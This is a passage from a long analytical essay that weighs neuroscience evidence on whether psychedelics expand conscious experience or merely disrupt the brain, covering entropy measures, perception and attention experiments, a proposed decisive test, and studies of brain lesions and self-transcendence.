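However, the volunteers had their eyes open during the pulses and were watching nature scenes on a screen. In the resting recordings, psilocybin raised diversity only with the eyes closed, and Mediano and colleagues found the effect of LSD weakest when people had something to watch. So the team compared resting activity in the condition where the drug's effect is strongest with pulse responses in a condition where it is weakest. They also tried to stimulate the higher visual cortex but could not aim the coil precisely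 enough to use the results, so the study leaves out one of the places where new experience is most likely to arise.

Carhart-Harris sees the result as favouring Lempel-Ziv complexity, since it detected the psychedelic state and the index did not. That argument assumes that psilocybin expands consciousness and that a good measure of consciousness should therefore rise. Someone who thinks the drug adds noise would say that the index correctly stayed the same.

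Computer models don't resolve this. *Effects of classic psychedelic drugs on turbulent signatures in brain dynamics* describes simulated brains fitted to scans of people on LSD, psilocybin or placebo. The simulations fitted to the drug scans responded less to disturbances than those fitted to the placebo scans, but encoded more information about the disturbances. *Transient destabilization of whole brain dynamics induced by N,N-Dimethyltryptamine (DMT)* instead reports a brief increase in responsiveness on DMT.

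### Does the score follow the experience?

If diversity reflected richness, people whose scores rose most should report the richest trips, but the evidence for this is patchy. In Schartner and colleagues' data, people whose scores rose more on psilocybin and ketamine reported stronger overall experiences, and the two people whose scores did not rise on psilocybin had the mildest trips. On LSD, scores correlated only with the intensity ratings that volunteers gave in the scanner, perhaps because the later questionnaire asked about the peak of the trip, which came about two hours before the recording. No single question correlated with diversity on all three drugs. With so few people, these correlations are about as uncertain as the one between blood flow and intensity in the 2012 study.

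Mediano and colleagues found that diversity followed the ratings fairly consistently, except while people watched the film. Ort and colleagues found no correlation as large as 0.5 between any of their complexity measures and any of the eleven scales. Siegel and colleagues report that the change in connectivity accounted for 81% of the variation in scores for mystical experience. But they pooled ten psilocybin sessions with six on methylphenidate, so some of that agreement must come from the difference between a psychedelic and a stimulant.

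According to Carhart-Harris, people whose EEG became more diverse on DMT also gave higher ratings for "richness of conscious experience". He also cites a 2026 study of 28 people taking psilocybin for the first time, in which a larger rise in diversity predicted better well-being a month later, through greater psychological insight. Neither finding shows that the more diverse activity was organised, since people might also find a noisy brain state rich or benefit from it.

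The rise in entropy has held up well in EEG and MEG. *How to set up a psychedelic study* (2025), a guide to research methods, calls it a consistent observation, and Carhart-Harris counts at least ten further EEG studies of DMT, LSD, psilocybin and ketamine that found it. Most failures to find it come from functional MRI, where researchers have used many different kinds of entropy that do not always agree. Carhart-Harris attributes these failures to the choice of measure and recommends measures that use the fine spatial detail of the scans. He may be right, but choosing measures after seeing which ones show the rise makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and only new data could show that the choice was a good one.

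Some of the rise may also come from muscle activity. With newer methods, most of it appears in the fast gamma rhythms, where tense muscles in the scalp and jaw can contaminate the recording. Schartner and colleagues saw traces of muscle activity in the LSD data, so they excluded everything above 30 Hz. Carhart-Harris warns that such filtering may hide a real effect. Both concerns are reasonable, but a rise that appears only in the fastest rhythms is more suspect than one that remains after filtering.

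The strongest evidence that the score tracks lost order as well as richness is the range of other conditions that raise it. Carhart-Harris's own review lists panic, mania, early psychosis and the moments before some epileptic seizures, along with meditation, awe and dreaming. In one study of THC, the main active compound in cannabis, the rise was larger in people with more psychotic symptoms, including disorganised thinking. He calls all of these states expanded, whether or not they are pleasant, but it would be just as natural to call several of them disordered.

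He accepts that the measure has this limit. He distinguishes unpredictability, which is greatest in pure noise, from structured complexity, which is greatest somewhere between rigid order and chaos. His hypothesis now mainly concerns unpredictability, and he concedes that nobody has yet found an equally reliable measure of structured complexity. Studies that ask whether psychedelics bring the brain closer to the balance point between order and chaos or push it past have reached both conclusions, depending on the measure. Cofré, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up*, add that the standard analyses score each signal separately and so miss how the signals relate to one another, where one would expect to find much of the structure.

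### Separating variety from noise

What distinguishes a new state from a noisy one is that it means something, in the modest sense that it goes with one experience and not another. Information theory has a way to measure this:

information about the experience = total variety of brain states − variety that remains when the experience is the same

Suppose a sober volunteer's brain activity has 2 bits of variety in total, and 1 bit among moments when she reports the same thing. Her brain states then carry 1 bit of information about her experience. On LSD, the total rises to 3 bits. If the variety among moments with the same report rises to 1.2 bits, the information rises to 1.8 bits, and most of the extra variety corresponds to differences in experience. If it rises to 2.2 bits instead, the information falls to 0.8 bits, and the extra variety is noise with respect to her experience. Lempel-Ziv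 complexity would go up in both cases.

To test this, researchers could ask volunteers lying with their eyes closed to press one button for geometric patterns, another for faces, another for scenes and another for nothing much. A computer would learn to identify these experiences from brain recordings of one session and then be tested on another, so that chance patterns in the first session could not inflate its accuracy. Each volunteer would need many hours of recording, as in Siegel and colleagues' design, and the researchers would have to check that the computer was not relying on eye movements or muscle tension. Volunteers will sometimes press the wrong button during a strong trip, which makes organised activity look noisy, so a rise in the information that recordings carry about the experience would be more convincing than a fall.

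The test would separate structure from noise better than it would separate release from disruption. The stripes in Ermentrout and Cowan's model of the visual cortex are organised, and a computer could probably learn to recognise them, but in that model the drug uncovers no suppressed experience. If total variety rose in session after session while the information stayed flat, even with careful button-pressing, it would be hard to argue that the drug had opened up a larger set of organised states.

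## Does more of the world get through?

If psychedelics open a filter on perception, people who take them should notice things they miss when sober. It is hard to tell from a brain recording whether extra activity means anything, but scores on tasks with right answers show whether people are taking in more of the world. Most researchers who have set such tasks wanted to measure impairment or study vision, and some of the tasks test for a filter much better than others.

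### Seeing still things move

The most basic question is whether people on psychedelics can see fainter things. In 2004 Olivia Carter, later Bayne's co-author, and her colleagues gave nine volunteers psilocybin and tested them on two kinds of movement. The volunteers detected the drift of faint stripes about as well as on placebo. They did worse at judging the common direction of a cloud of dots in which some moved together and the rest moved at random. Cells early in the visual system can register drifting stripes, but the brain has to combine signals from across the screen to find the common direction of many dots.

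Vejmola, Šíchová and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Species Evidence for Psilocin-Induced Visual Distortions*, gave 21 people a strong dose of psilocybin (about 18 mg for someone weighing 70 kg) and asked them whether pictures on a screen were moving. Each picture, a face or a plain ellipsoid, appeared for eight seconds and either stayed still or warped. The volunteers answered correctly 98.7% of the time on placebo and 76.0% on psilocybin. Six people could not do the task at the drug's peak, so these figures come from the other 15 and probably understate the impairment.

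The typical mistake was to see a still picture as moving, especially if it showed a face. If half the pictures were still and every mistake was of this kind, the volunteers called 48% of the still pictures moving. Their answers would then have carried about 0.33 bits of information about whether a picture was moving, compared with about 0.9 bits on placebo. As with the drifting wall in the earlier example, people saw more movement but were worse at telling what was really moving.

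Psilocin also made six rats worse at telling moving stripes from still ones, but it affected them much less when they had to tell a black screen from a white one. The rats can't have expected the drug to change how they saw motion, so expectation alone is unlikely to explain the human result.

### The influence of the surroundings

The sober brain's habits help in most tests of perception, but in a visual illusion, a habit causes the mistake. If a psychedelic weakened that habit, people would see the illusion more accurately, so illusions are a good test of whether psychedelics open the filter.

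One such illusion is contrast surround suppression. A patch of grey stripes looks fainter inside a ring of bolder stripes, partly because cells in V1 damp the activity of their neighbours and partly because higher visual areas send inhibitory signals back. People with schizophrenia show the illusion less, so losing some of this damping can make a person judge the patch more accurately. In mice, the psychedelic DOI weakens the damping between cells. Someone who thinks psychedelics remove inhibition would therefore expect them to weaken the illusion in people.

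The first human test found the opposite. Schallmo, Jungers and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger visual surround suppression under psilocybin*, gave volunteers 25 mg of psilocybin on one occasion and niacin, a vitamin, on another. Psilocybin made the illusion stronger in six people, and in the five who had usable EEG recordings, the surrounding stripes also reduced the brain's response to the patch more than before. The experiment was part of Link Swanson's doctoral thesis, *Psychedelic Vision* (2022), in which he argues that psychedelics increase the influence of context at several levels of the mind, from vision to thought. Six people are too few to establish that, and he calls the results preliminary.

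*Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception* (Jaeckel, Logvinski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with very small doses. Thirty people completed three sessions, one each with placebo, 10 micrograms of LSD and 20 micrograms of LSD, in an order that neither they nor the researchers knew. In each session they looked at a striped patch of 50% contrast inside a higher-contrast ring and said whether its contrast looked higher or lower than that of a second patch without a ring. The researchers varied the second patch to find the contrast at which the two looked equal. The ring made the 50% patch look as if it had about 35% contrast, and LSD did not change this. The data were about 200 times more probable under a model without a drug effect than under one with it, although this ratio depends on how large an effect the second model allows for.

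The volunteers still noticed a difference. On scales running 50 points in each direction from "normal", 20 micrograms moved the average rating about 7 points towards "blurrier" and about 3 towards "more saturated". They had "more experience" in the sense that colours looked more vivid, but there was no gain in what they could see.

This null result does not contradict the pilot. By Jaeckel and colleagues' conversion, 20 micrograms of LSD is equivalent to about 4 mg of psilocybin, less than a sixth of the dose Schallmo's team gave. The volunteers also did the task four hours after the dose, after the effects had peaked, and only 24 people gave usable data.

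A third experiment used doses in between and the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. In *Psilocybin alters visual contextual computations*, Aqil, de Hollander and Dumoulin gave 18 people placebo, 5 mg and 10 mg of psilocybin in separate sessions. The circle looked 6% smaller than its true size on placebo, 8.3% smaller on 5 mg and 9.6% smaller on 10 mg. Psilocybin did not affect the volunteers' judgements when no other circles were present, so the drug had not simply made them careless.

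The team also scanned the volunteers, and the scans do not obviously match the illusion results. In the visual cortex of 12 people, 10 mg of psilocybin weakened the damping that a stimulus causes around itself but left the main response to the stimulus almost unchanged. The weaker damping matches the results in DOI-treated mice but not the EEG results from the pilot. The scans measured blood oxygen, but Aqil and colleagues could not explain the result by blood flow alone, even when they allowed the shape of the blood response to differ between doses. If they are right, an inhibitory process in the visual cortex weakened and people's judgements got worse.

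A supporter of the release view could reply that psilocybin lets more of the surroundings through. A sober person can partly ignore the surrounding circles when judging the middle one, and someone on psilocybin can't. This is a reasonable reading, and it would make the stronger illusion evidence of weaker selection. But if it is right, people on psilocybin should also know more about the surrounding circles, such as their exact size or number, and the experimenters asked only about the middle one.

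### Where the eyes go

Someone who looks at a photograph for three seconds can fix on only a few places, so eye movements are themselves a kind of filter. In *Psilocybin-induced modulation of visual salience processing*, Muller, Cavanna and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 23 volunteers who took their own mushrooms in a house. Each volunteer swallowed 3 g of dried mushrooms on one day and 0.5 g on another, roughly 30 to 35 mg and 5 mg of the active compounds, and a helper hid which dose was which. The volunteers then looked at 100 photographs for three seconds each. The team scored how conspicuous each part of a photograph was using a computer model trained on records of where sober people look.

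On the high dose, people looked more at the conspicuous parts of a scene, although they divided their glances more evenly among them. Their eyes also made shorter jumps. Muller and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to look away from whatever has caught their eye. If psychedelics turned the spotlight of adult attention into Gopnik's lantern, people might instead look more often at the parts that sober people skip. Swanson's idea that people on psychedelics study things they would usually ignore, such as the folds of a curtain, fits the shorter jumps but not the stronger pull of conspicuous objects.

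The evidence is modest. After exclusions, fewer than 18 people contributed eye-movement data, and the volunteers correctly guessed their dose on 42 of 46 days. Muller and colleagues also measured only where people looked, so someone who stared at a face may still have taken in more of the background than usual.

### Repeated and surprising signals

Sensory gating, the brain's damping of repeated or irrelevant input, is closer than any illusion to what most people imagine as a filter. If Vollenweider and Geyer's model of the thalamus is right, psychedelics should weaken this gating.

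The oldest test measures how much people blink at a sudden loud noise. They blink less if a faint sound comes just before it, an effect called prepulse inhibition, which tends to be weaker in people with schizophrenia. In 2007 Vollenweider and colleagues reported that psilocybin weakened this inhibition when the sounds were 30 milliseconds apart and strengthened it when they were 120 milliseconds or more apart. Psilocybin therefore seems to reduce filtering at short gaps and increase it at longer ones. Muller and colleagues cite increased prepulse inhibition as a sign that psychedelics broaden the "bandwidth" of perception, which is puzzling, since stronger inhibition means that the second sound has less effect. Blinking also doesn't measure how well the person heard either sound.

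Other experiments compare the brain's responses to repeated and surprising stimuli. According to PsyPost's *Psilocybin appears to alter how the brain integrates tactile sensory inputs* (2021), Katrin Preller and her colleagues gave volunteers a series of mostly identical touches, with a few different ones, while recording their brains with fMRI and EEG. On psilocybin, the brain's responses to the two kinds of touch differed less. The EEG "mismatch" response, which appears when a stimulus breaks a pattern, was also smaller.

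A drug can shrink the difference between the brain's responses to surprising and repeated touches in two ways. Suppose a sober brain responds with a strength of 2 to a repeated touch and 8 to a surprising one. If a drug stopped the damping of repeated touches, both responses would be 8. If a drug instead removed the extra response to surprise, both would be 2. The difference is zero in each case, but only the first drug lets more sensory input through.

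Muller and colleagues summarise an experiment in which the brain's response to new sounds shrank and its response to familiar ones grew. The stronger response to familiar sounds is the clearest sign of weaker gating in any of this research, and it supports the release view. The weaker response to new sounds is harder for that view to explain, because a brain with an open filter should still register something new. Together, the changes suggest that the brain became worse at telling new sounds from familiar ones, but neither shows that people heard more.

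### Attention and memory

Yousefi, Lietz and colleagues (2025), in *Acute effects of psilocybin on attention and executive functioning in healthy volunteers*, pooled 13 studies of psilocybin. Because the tests were scored differently, they measured the difference between the drug and the comparison condition in standard deviations. Reaction times were 1.13 standard deviations slower on psilocybin (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.7), an estimate based on only six of the studies, and the delay grew with the dose. Some studies with unremarkable results appeared to have gone unpublished, but the slowing remained after a correction for this.

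Accuracy fell by 0.45 standard deviations, with an interval from a fall of 0.93 to a rise of 0.03. Yousefi and colleagues say in their summary that psilocybin did not affect accuracy. This is too generous to the drug, because the interval is consistent with a large fall but at most a very small average improvement. Some people seem to protect their accuracy by slowing down. In one of the studies, volunteers matched symbols to digits against the clock after 10, 20 or 30 mg. They attempted far fewer items as the dose rose, but the proportion they got right increased slightly at every dose.

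Most of these tests can't distinguish an open filter from a faulty brain. In the Stroop test, for example, people see the word "green" in red ink and have to name the ink color. Psilocybin slowed them by about one standard deviation and reduced their accuracy by 0.85 standard deviations, and ketanserin lessened both effects. People who couldn't shut out the word would do badly, but so would people who were confused. The same applies to tests in which people have to remember the letter before last and forget the earlier ones.

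An experiment by Carter and her colleagues is more informative. About two hours after taking roughly 15 mg of psilocybin, volunteers had to keep track of several moving objects among others that looked identical. Their accuracy fell by 1.3 standard deviations. In a separate test, they had to remember the order in which squares lit up, and they made somewhat more mistakes, but the difference was not significant. Carter and her colleagues suggested that the volunteers still had the capacity to follow the objects but could no longer ignore the distracting ones. The release view needs this kind of weaker selection, but the explanation is a guess, because nobody asked the volunteers where the distractors had gone. If they had lost track of the targets because they were taking in everything, they should have been unusually good at saying where the distractors were.

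A cueing experiment is a better test because selective attention hurts performance on some of its trials. People see a signal on the side of the screen where they should expect a target, but sometimes the target appears on the other side. Sober people respond more slowly on those trials because they have already moved their attention to the wrong place. If psilocybin loosened attention, a misleading signal should matter less, but it mattered more in volunteers who had taken about 14 mg. They had trouble moving their attention away from the signalled place, especially when the target was on the right. This agrees with the eye-movement results, where people also seemed to get stuck.

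Judging time makes different demands, since people have to hold an interval in memory and reproduce it. In a 2007 study by Marc Wittmann and colleagues, psilocybin made people worse at reproducing intervals longer than about two and a half seconds and at tapping in time to slow beats. Jaeckel and colleagues note that low doses of LSD have also changed how people reproduce intervals. So when moments feel fuller or longer, people don't judge their duration more accurately.

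*Cognitive functioning associated with acute and subacute effects of classic psychedelics* (Basedow, Majić and colleagues, 2024) is a broader review of tests given to people on full doses of LSD, psilocybin, DMT, mescaline, ayahuasca and a few related drugs. Its counts overlap because a study with several tests can appear in more than one column.

| Ability | Studies | Found impairment | Found no effect | Found improvement |
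|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 21 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Executive functions (planning, switching, inhibiting) | 24 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| Attention | 23 | 15 | 9 | 0 |

The six improvements do not form a pattern that would suggest a filter. The one in memory was found with DOM, a synthetic drug, and those in executive functions with ayahuasca, LSD and mescaline. With dozens of tests and many small samples, some improvements would occur by chance. Weaker selection should be easiest to see in attention, and none of the 23 studies found an improvement there. But a test that rewards people for ignoring things would not detect a benefit from noticing them.

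The quality of the research is poor. Basedow and colleagues assessed 83 studies, including some on MDMA, with a standard tool for judging trials and found a high risk of bias in all of them, mainly because people on a strong psychedelic know they have taken it. Someone who expects to be muddled may try less hard, which would exaggerate the impairment.

### What happens to a picture in the brain

If people learn no more about the world on psychedelics, the drugs may be weakening signals from the senses inside the brain. The earliest evidence came from experiments on anaesthetised cats in the 1950s. *Neural mechanisms of psychedelic visual imagery* (Stoliker, Preller and colleagues, 2024) describes how LSD reduced the responses of the visual part of the thalamus when researchers stimulated the nerve fibres from the eye. If LSD had opened a gate in the thalamus, those responses should have increased.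 In later experiments on mice, the psychedelic DOI reduced the visual cortex's responses to images, although cells kept their preferences for particular places and patterns.

In people, the evidence for weaker signals depends on which brain response is measured. In an experiment on 26 men described in *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders*, psilocybin reduced the N170, a brain response that appears about 170 milliseconds after somebody sees an object. The reduction went along with visual distortions and hallucinations. The alpha rhythm normally weakens when a picture appears, but psilocybin had already weakened it, so the picture could hardly reduce it further. It was as if the visual cortex were already processing something. Ketanserin prevented all these changes.

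Some of the brain's responses do not shrink. In Aqil and colleagues' scans, the main response to a stimulus was almost the same on 10 mg as on placebo. The MEG experiment with intravenous psilocybin found no change in the fast rhythms that appear when people look at a pattern, and Zirkel and colleagues saw no change in how cells near the surface of the mouse visual cortex responded to stripes. At moderate doses, the first stages of vision may therefore work more or less normally, while the later steps, in which the brain assembles objects, are more impaired. This would also explain why Carter's volunteers could see faint stripes but had trouble with clouds of dots.

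Some researchers think that the brain fills the gap with its own material. In *Psychedelic 5-HT2A agonist increases spontaneous and evoked 5-Hz oscillations*, White, Azimi and colleagues (2026) filmed activity across the top of the brain in mice whose nerve cells glow according to their voltage. The mice saw brief moving stripes before and after an injection of DOI or a similar drug. Waves of about five cycles a second sometimes followed in the visual cortex and in the retrosplenial cortex, which links the cortex with the hippocampus. After the injection, the waves came more often, lasted longer and were stronger. When there was nothing on the screen, they also occurred about twice as often in the visual cortex as before the injection.

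In Ruhr University Bochum's *How Psychedelic Drugs Affect the Brain* (2026), team leader Dirk Jancke says the brain generates more of its perceptions from memory, "a bit like partial dreaming". His colleague Callum White explains that information about the outside world becomes harder to access and the brain fills the gap with fragments of memory.

The data from White and colleagues do not show that memories were filling in the picture. Waves in the retrosplenial cortex lagged those in the visual cortex by about 18 milliseconds and, after a picture, rarely occurred there alone. White and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex sometimes sets off waves in the retrosplenial cortex. If memories were filling in the picture, one would also expect signals from the retrosplenial cortex to the visual cortex, but the recordings do not show any. The five mice had no task, so nobody knows whether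 they saw the stripes less well or saw anything that was not there. Earlier research links such waves to familiar images, which gives the memory interpretation some support but does not establish it.

Stoliker and colleagues looked for a similar shift in people. They scanned volunteers who lay with their eyes closed after 0.2 mg of psilocybin per kilogram, and fitted a model of how four brain regions influence one another. The model explained the scans best if visual regions had become less sensitive to input and higher regions inhibited the early visual cortex less. *Stroboscopic light stimulation as a controllable probe of the psilocybin state* notes that this analysis included only 20 of the 24 volunteers, and that Stoliker and colleagues did not find the stronger upward flow that REBUS predicts. Here too, the volunteers had no picture to perceive. "Sensitivity to input" is a quantity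 in the model that the researchers inferred from blood-oxygen signals, which psychedelics can distort.

People on these drugs still respond to their surroundings. *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* reports that in Stoliker's 62-person study, brain activity on psilocybin formed patterns that depended on whether people were resting, meditating, listening to music or watching a film. Networks that usually handle the inner and outer worlds separately worked together, most clearly in people who felt continuous with their environment. But a brain state can depend on music without carrying more detail about it, as a person's mood can.

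### Tasks that a looser filter should improve

No experiment has yet clearly shown that psychedelics improve performance by reducing interference from normal selection. The illusions got stronger or stayed the same, and misleading cues impaired performance more than usual.

Three results come closer. The first concerns the "attentional blink", in which people watching a rapid stream of letters often miss the second of two digits if it comes soon after the first, because they are still busy with the first. Paying less attention to the first digit could let them see the second. In Yousefi and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment with about 0.8 mg of psilocybin, a dose too small to cause a trip, accuracy rose by 0.3 standard deviations. However, Basedow and colleagues count what appears to be the same experiment among those with no significant effect on attention. The gain would support the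 release view only if it occurred mainly when the digits were close together, since greater alertness alone would improve accuracy at every spacing.

Small doses also improved performance on a pencil-and-paper test in which people mark targets among similar shapes. The proportion of correct decisions rose by 0.4 standard deviations after about 3 mg and by 0.62 after about 8 mg, then fell by 0.25 at 15 mg and by 0.58 at 22 mg. It looks as if a little extra noise or excitement helped and more of it hurt. A weakened filter doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the test rewards filtering. Another study with the same test found that 8 mg made overall performance much worse.

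Loose word associations are the most interesting of the three. People recognise a word faster if they have just seen a related one, so "sour" speeds up "lemon". An indirectly related word sometimes helps too, as "sweet" might speed up "lemon" by way of "sour". In 1996 Manfred Spitzer and his colleagues found that psilocybin increased this indirect help, and they suggested that it brings to mind things that normally remain inactive. This is close to what Brogaard and Gatzia expect from the loss of constraints on thought, and the drug did make something more available. But volunteers on psilocybin recognised words more slowly overall than sober people. The associations were also already in their memories, so the experiment supports the version of the release view in which most of the released material comes from inside the brain.

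Another candidate is an illusion in which people see a bright triangle whose edges are not on the paper, because the brain completes it from the notches at its corners. Kometer reports in *The 5-HT2A/1A Agonist Psilocybin Disrupts Modal Object Completion Associated with Visual Hallucinations* that psilocybin reduced the N170 brain response to such figures in 17 people, and more so at a higher dose. Someone who failed to see the triangle would, in a sense, see the paper more accurately. But that would be a strange kind of expansion, since the same volunteers reported hallucinations, and a smaller brain response does not prove that the triangle had vanished.

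### A test that could decide it

Fu and colleagues' surprise question would test for a filter better than any of these tasks. People who have been locating an animal among items of clothing are unexpectedly asked to name it. A few additions would make the results much easier to interpret.

The display should last perhaps 150 milliseconds instead of a second, followed immediately by a jumble of shapes to erase any afterimage. People can't move their eyes to a new place in that time, so the tendency to stare at conspicuous things could not affect what they took in. A pilot study on sober people would show whether they could still find the animal. The surprise should also include a question about one of the items of clothing. The volunteers had to pay attention to the animal at least briefly but had no reason to attend to the clothing, so the clothing is the stricter test of whether unattended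 things get through.

The dose should be about 5 to 10 mg of psilocybin. Aqil and colleagues found that these doses changed what people saw without noticeably impairing their ability to keep their eyes still or do a simple task. The experimenters should also compare how often people find the animal, because if volunteers can no longer do this easy part, we can learn little from their results on the hard part.

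The experiment would need four groups, receiving placebo, psilocybin, psilocybin after ketanserin, or ketanserin alone. If psilocybin improved people's answers by acting on the 5-HT2A receptor, ketanserin, which blocks that receptor, should remove the gain. Ketanserin can make people drowsy, so the group taking it alone would show whether it affects the answers by itself. Blocking the receptor would also help a little to control for expectation, because people in the third group would know they might have taken psilocybin but would feel much less of its effect.

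The number of people needed depends on how large the gain is. If psilocybin raised correct answers about the animal from 46%, the sober adults' score, to 86%, the five-year-olds' score, about 18 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it raised them to 70%, each group would need about 62. Four groups of that size would come to nearly 250 people, four times as many as in the 62-person study, which was the largest collection of psychedelic brain scans from a single site. Answering the questions takes only a few minutes, however, and only some of the volunteers would need brain recordings. (A trial listed on Syfrah, a website that copies entries from trial registers, plans to scan 80 people on psilocybin while they do a visual task, so a study with recordings from that many people seems possible.)

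The recordings would be most useful for finding out where a gain or loss arises. A computer can learn to guess from EEG which animal was on the screen. It would have to learn separately in each group, because psilocybin changes the EEG signals and a program trained on sober brains might fail for that reason alone. EEG also avoids the uncertainty about blood flow. The surprise question works only once per person, but EEG gives a measurement on every round, so the volunteers could do 200 rounds or more before that question.

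Suppose the computer guesses the animal equally well in all groups from the first fifth of a second of activity, and on placebo its guesses drop to chance once the person has found the animal. If its guesses stay good for longer on psilocybin, and the volunteers also answer the surprise questions better, then the drug has let through information that the sober brain discards. That would be strong evidence for the release view, and added noise could not explain it. If the guesses were worse from the start and the answers were no better, that would support the disruption view and the idea that the brain turns away from outside input.

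A third pattern would bear on the idea of hidden experience. The computer might guess the animal equally well in sober people and those on psilocybin, even late in each round, while only those on psilocybin could name it. This would mean the sober brain had kept information that the person couldn't report. The computer's reading of the signals couldn't show whether the person had also experienced the animal, but this would be the first result from a psychedelic experiment to identify specific information about which to ask that question.

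## Does weakening the brain in other ways expand experience?

If the sober brain contains a filter, some other ways of impairing the brain, such as tumours, bullet wounds and the loss of oxygen when the heart stops, should loosen it too. People should then report something like a trip without having taken a psychedelic. In Scientific American, Kastrup and Kelly argue that they do. They point out that transformative experiences occur in circumstances that have little in common physiologically with the psychedelic state, and they think a broad "reducing valve" like Huxley's accounts for all of them more naturally.

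Even if no other way of weakening the brain expanded experience, the filter hypothesis could still be true, because a filter might respond to only one kind of interference. The infant toe reflex, for example, returns only after damage to particular pathways. If almost any interference expanded experience, the trip would begin to look like a common symptom of many different faults. The release view is strongest if only a few kinds of damage expand experience and they all weaken the same inhibitor.

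Neither rival view claims that brain damage never enriches experience, so a few cases in which it does can't refute either one. Kastrup compares his cases to a black swan because even one has to fit our theory of swans, but a black swan refutes only the claim that all swans are white. It matters more how often brain damage enriches experience, and which kinds of damage do so.

### More spiritual after surgery

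The most famous case is a study of 88 patients with brain tumours by the neuroscientist Cosimo Urgesi and his colleagues, which Weaver reports in *Brain surgery boosts spirituality*. Twenty of the patients lost no brain tissue in the operation. Three to seven days after surgery, patients who had lost tissue in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, reported more "self-transcendence" than before. Patients with frontal tumours did not.

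The study used a true-or-false questionnaire and did not observe patients' experiences directly. One item describes often getting so absorbed in an activity that one feels detached from time and place. A few days after an operation, patients can hardly know whether this happens to them more often, so a new answer may mean only that they see themselves differently. The neuroscientist Richard Davidson called the questionnaire "a coarse measure that includes some strange items". Relief at having survived can't be the whole explanation, though, because the frontal patients had survived too.

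Healey, Sanchez-Gama and colleagues (2026), in *A network for self-transcendence derived from patients with brain lesions*, reanalysed the 88 cases using lesion network mapping. They used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which regions are normally connected to each patient's damaged area, then tested which connections were associated with a change in the score. Scores rose when the damaged area was normally connected to regions at the back of the brain's midline, and fell when it was normally connected to the brainstem and the front of the midline.

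Damage to some networks lowered the scores, which counts against the idea that weakening the brain generally widens experience. The results fit the release view better. The network linked to higher scores overlaps with the default mode network, which Carhart-Harris had already proposed as the inhibitor, and Healey and colleagues call the posterior regions a "functional brake". But they did not measure the patients' own connections, and "brake" is an interpretation. Regions at the back of the brain also help to combine the senses into a feeling of where one's body is. Mind & Life Institute's *Neural mechanisms of self-transcendence* raises the possibility that self-transcendence comes partly from reduced activity in areas that do this. If so, the patients had lost part of normal perception, and the loss showed up on the questionnaire as transcendence.

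Parietal damage can also narrow experience. After a stroke in the right parietal lobe, some people ignore everything on their left and eat only the food on the right side of their plate.

### Veterans with frontal injuries

Frontal surgery did not raise the scores of Urgesi's patients, but another study linked frontal injury to more mystical experience. *Neural correlates of mystical experience* (Cristofori, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2016) compared 116 Vietnam veterans who had penetrating head injuries with 32 uninjured men. Veterans with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, reported markedly more mystical experience.

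This study also relied on a questionnaire about past experiences, with items such as "I have had an experience that was both timeless and spaceless." The veterans answered it some forty years after their injuries, so an experience they reported could have come before the injury or decades after it. The team used intelligence scores from before the injuries to conclude that earlier differences between the men could not explain the result, but those scores don't show whether a man had already had a vision.

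A later review by several of the same researchers, *The neural underpinning of religious beliefs* (Cristofori, Cohen-Zimerman and colleagues, 2022), reports that damage to the same area was also associated with more fundamentalist beliefs, along with less flexible thinking and less openness. Psychedelics, by contrast, have made people more open in some studies. This complicates the idea of an opened filter, because even if the injuries let in more experience, they seem to have left the men less willing to consider other points of view.

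If less tissue in these places means less filtering, healthy people who naturally have less of it should report more mystical experiences. Van Elk and Snoek (2019), in *The relationship between individual differences in gray matter volume and religiosity*, tested this in 211 people, having published their hypotheses in advance. They found no link between mystical experiences and the volume of the parietal and temporal regions that earlier work had suggested, or of any other region. Natural differences in volume are much smaller than the loss from a bullet wound, so this result doesn't refute the lesion studies, but it doesn't support them either.

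### Hidden skills and magnetic pulses

The neuroscientist Allan Snyder used tasks with right answers, rather than questionnaires, to argue that everybody has skills the brain normally suppresses. *Explaining and inducing savant skills* (Snyder, 2009) starts with savants, people who have a mental disability, usually autism, and an extraordinary ability in something like drawing or calendar calculation. Some people suddenly acquire such a skill after a stroke, a head injury or the onset of dementia, and Snyder also cites cases under the influence of hallucinogens.

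He proposes that every brain holds detailed, half-processed information but keeps it out of awareness once it has labeled the object. We see "a horse" and then cannot draw one, although our visual system must have registered the shape of its legs. This is the latent-capacity form of the release view, in which the inhibitor is the set of networks that handle concepts, especially in the left anterior temporal lobe.

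Snyder and his colleagues tried to quieten this area in healthy people by aiming slow magnetic pulses at it for 15 minutes. *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003) describes the first attempt, with 11 male students. Four students' drawings changed in style but did not necessarily improve. Two of those four also became better at noticing a repeated word, such as a second "the", in a familiar proverb. In a later experiment, 12 people saw between 50 and 150 items on a screen for a second and a half and guessed the number. Ten guessed better right after the pulses, and eight of those got worse again an hour later. None of the eight showed that pattern after fake stimulation.

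The researchers measured performance directly, and the number task is the kind of test needed to support the release view. But the effect has not held up well. Snyder called the evidence preliminary and asked for independent replication. The Australian psychologist Robyn Young had already looked for such an effect in 2004. Of her 17 volunteers, 5 improved somewhat on savant-type tasks, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. A follow-up found no effect.

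Snyder's group went on to use weak electric currents. Chi and Snyder (2011), in *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, gave 60 people a puzzle that requires a new way of looking at the problem. With fake stimulation, 20% solved it. Three times that share solved it when the current quietened the left anterior temporal lobe and excited the right. If the volunteers were split evenly among the three conditions, that is 4 people against 12. Exciting the right side might have produced the gain without releasing anything. Aihara, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, excited the right side in 66 people and found no significant effect on verbal puzzles. They used a different kind of puzzle, so both results can be true.

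### Short of oxygen

Kastrup's most striking cases in Scientific American involve a lack of oxygen, which clearly impairs the brain. Teenagers half-strangle themselves in the "choking game" to feel self-transcendence. Pilots who black out during violent acceleration report "memorable dreams". Some people who survive a cardiac arrest describe near-death experiences, with insights and imagery that seem to them far richer than ordinary life. All of this evidence comes from what people remember afterwards.

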